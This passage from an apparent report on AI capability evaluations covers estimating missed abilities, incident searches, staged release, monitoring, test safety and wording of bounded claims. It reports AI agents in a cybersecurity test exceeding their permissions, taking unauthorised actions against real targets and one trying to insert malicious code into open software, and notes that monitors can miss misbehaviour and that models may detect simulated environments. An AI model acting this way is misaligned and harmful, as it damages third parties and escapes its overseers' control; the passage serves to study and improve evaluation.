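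If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings indicates how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. When one team finds *n*₁ items, the other finds *n*₂ and both find *m* of the same items, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two teams find 20 and 15 unexpected abilities, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all the abilities are equally easy to find. If the teams share blind spots, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

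Outside teams also need to learn what a company's employees already know. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff and none could read its internal messages. She values interviews with employees because "[t]hey help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

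The public may still be unable to check what the teams find. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on evidence Anthropic had removed. Readers therefore at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

#### Incident reports

An incident can reveal an ability that no test was designed to detect, provided somebody notices it. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity runs missed one of the four cases in which its models had entered real systems, because the search left out a set of runs with internet access. The case happened in January, and the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

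Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search is sensitive, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four also came from tests built by the same outside firm, so they provide little evidence of how well the search would recognise other kinds of incident.

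#### Staged release and monitoring

A developer that first releases a model to a small group of users can discover common surprises while it can still change its plans, but may miss rare ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a dangerous new use. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a user, whereas a release to a million almost certainly would. Early users may also be unusually trustworthy, in which case the trial will reveal little about what criminals would attempt. And a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot reverse the release.

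Monitoring can continue for as long as people use the model through the developer's service. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the company from seeing what the model would have done next. Before release, OpenAI has new models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates tool responses. This covers a wider range of situations than fixed tests, but only situations that resemble past use, and inconsistencies in the simulation can reveal that it is artificial.

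### When full elicitation makes a test dangerous

Testers who want the highest score remove a model's safeguards, give it powerful tools and let it work for a long time. If the model then does something unexpected, it may cause real harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access during a cybersecurity test because real attackers would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how some of the agents used that access against real targets. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open software project. AISI found no evidence of resulting damage.

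AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, and it was able to resume most of its work. Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. According to Diario TI, the company now wants outside testers to isolate models from the internet by default, check the configuration before every test, state which actions they allow and watch the runs live.

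Anthropic returned to the problem in November in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The guidance is mainly about how likely a model is to cause harm, not how capable it is, but both kinds of test may require evaluators to switch off safeguards. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying "we have hardened our evaluation environments." Anthropic had also temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and it monitored web-search tests in real time because they needed a connection.

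These precautions are justified, but they can lower a model's score. An agent without internet access cannot download a tool or look up an unfamiliar program the way a real attacker could. A monitor may also stop a legitimate attempt. METR's 2024 guidelines classify problems caused by a restricted environment as spurious failures, so evaluators can treat them like crashes. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and the monitor stops 10 others, the team should report a range of 30% to 40% and use the upper end for its bound.

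A team can estimate the remaining loss with harmless tasks, for example by giving the model ordinary programming problems with and without internet access and comparing the scores. If the score falls from 60% to 52% without access, the team knows roughly how much to allow for, although the loss may be larger on dangerous tasks. The team can also put manuals and software packages inside the isolated environment, which restores some of what the agent lost.

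Engineers also have to choose the barriers before the test has measured what the model can do. They can start with few tools and a small budget inside strong barriers, and increase both in stages. After each stage, they can add a generous margin to the result to help judge whether the barriers are strong enough for the next. This takes longer than testing with all the tools and the full budget from the start, and a sudden jump in performance could still exceed the margin.

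### How to word a bounded claim

Batalis (2026) suggests two questions for readers of any evaluation in *What Did We Actually Measure?*: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by an international network of government evaluators, recommends publishing enough information for people to understand a result and use it responsibly. A developer could meet both standards by putting the conditions into the claim itself. For the invented intrusion test, the wording might be:

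> As of 1 December 2026, we estimate that a group of up to five professional programmers, using this model through our monitored service and spending no more than $10,000 per target, would complete at most 50% of the tasks in our intrusion test. Two of our 40 earlier estimates of this kind proved too low. We measured 30% using a non-refusing version of the model, fine-tuned on similar tasks and tested with two scaffolds and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. We then added 8 points for larger budgets and 12 for better tools. The same procedure recovered the hidden ability in all 32 models where we had planted one, which supports a sensitivity of at least 91% for abilities hidden in that way. This estimate does not cover stolen weights, groups of cooperating agents or other kinds of attack. It expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if a new tool raises a comparable model's score by more than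 12 points.

Few teams could fill in every part of this claim today. The sensitivity would be the hardest, and a team without a figure for it should write "sensitivity not measured."
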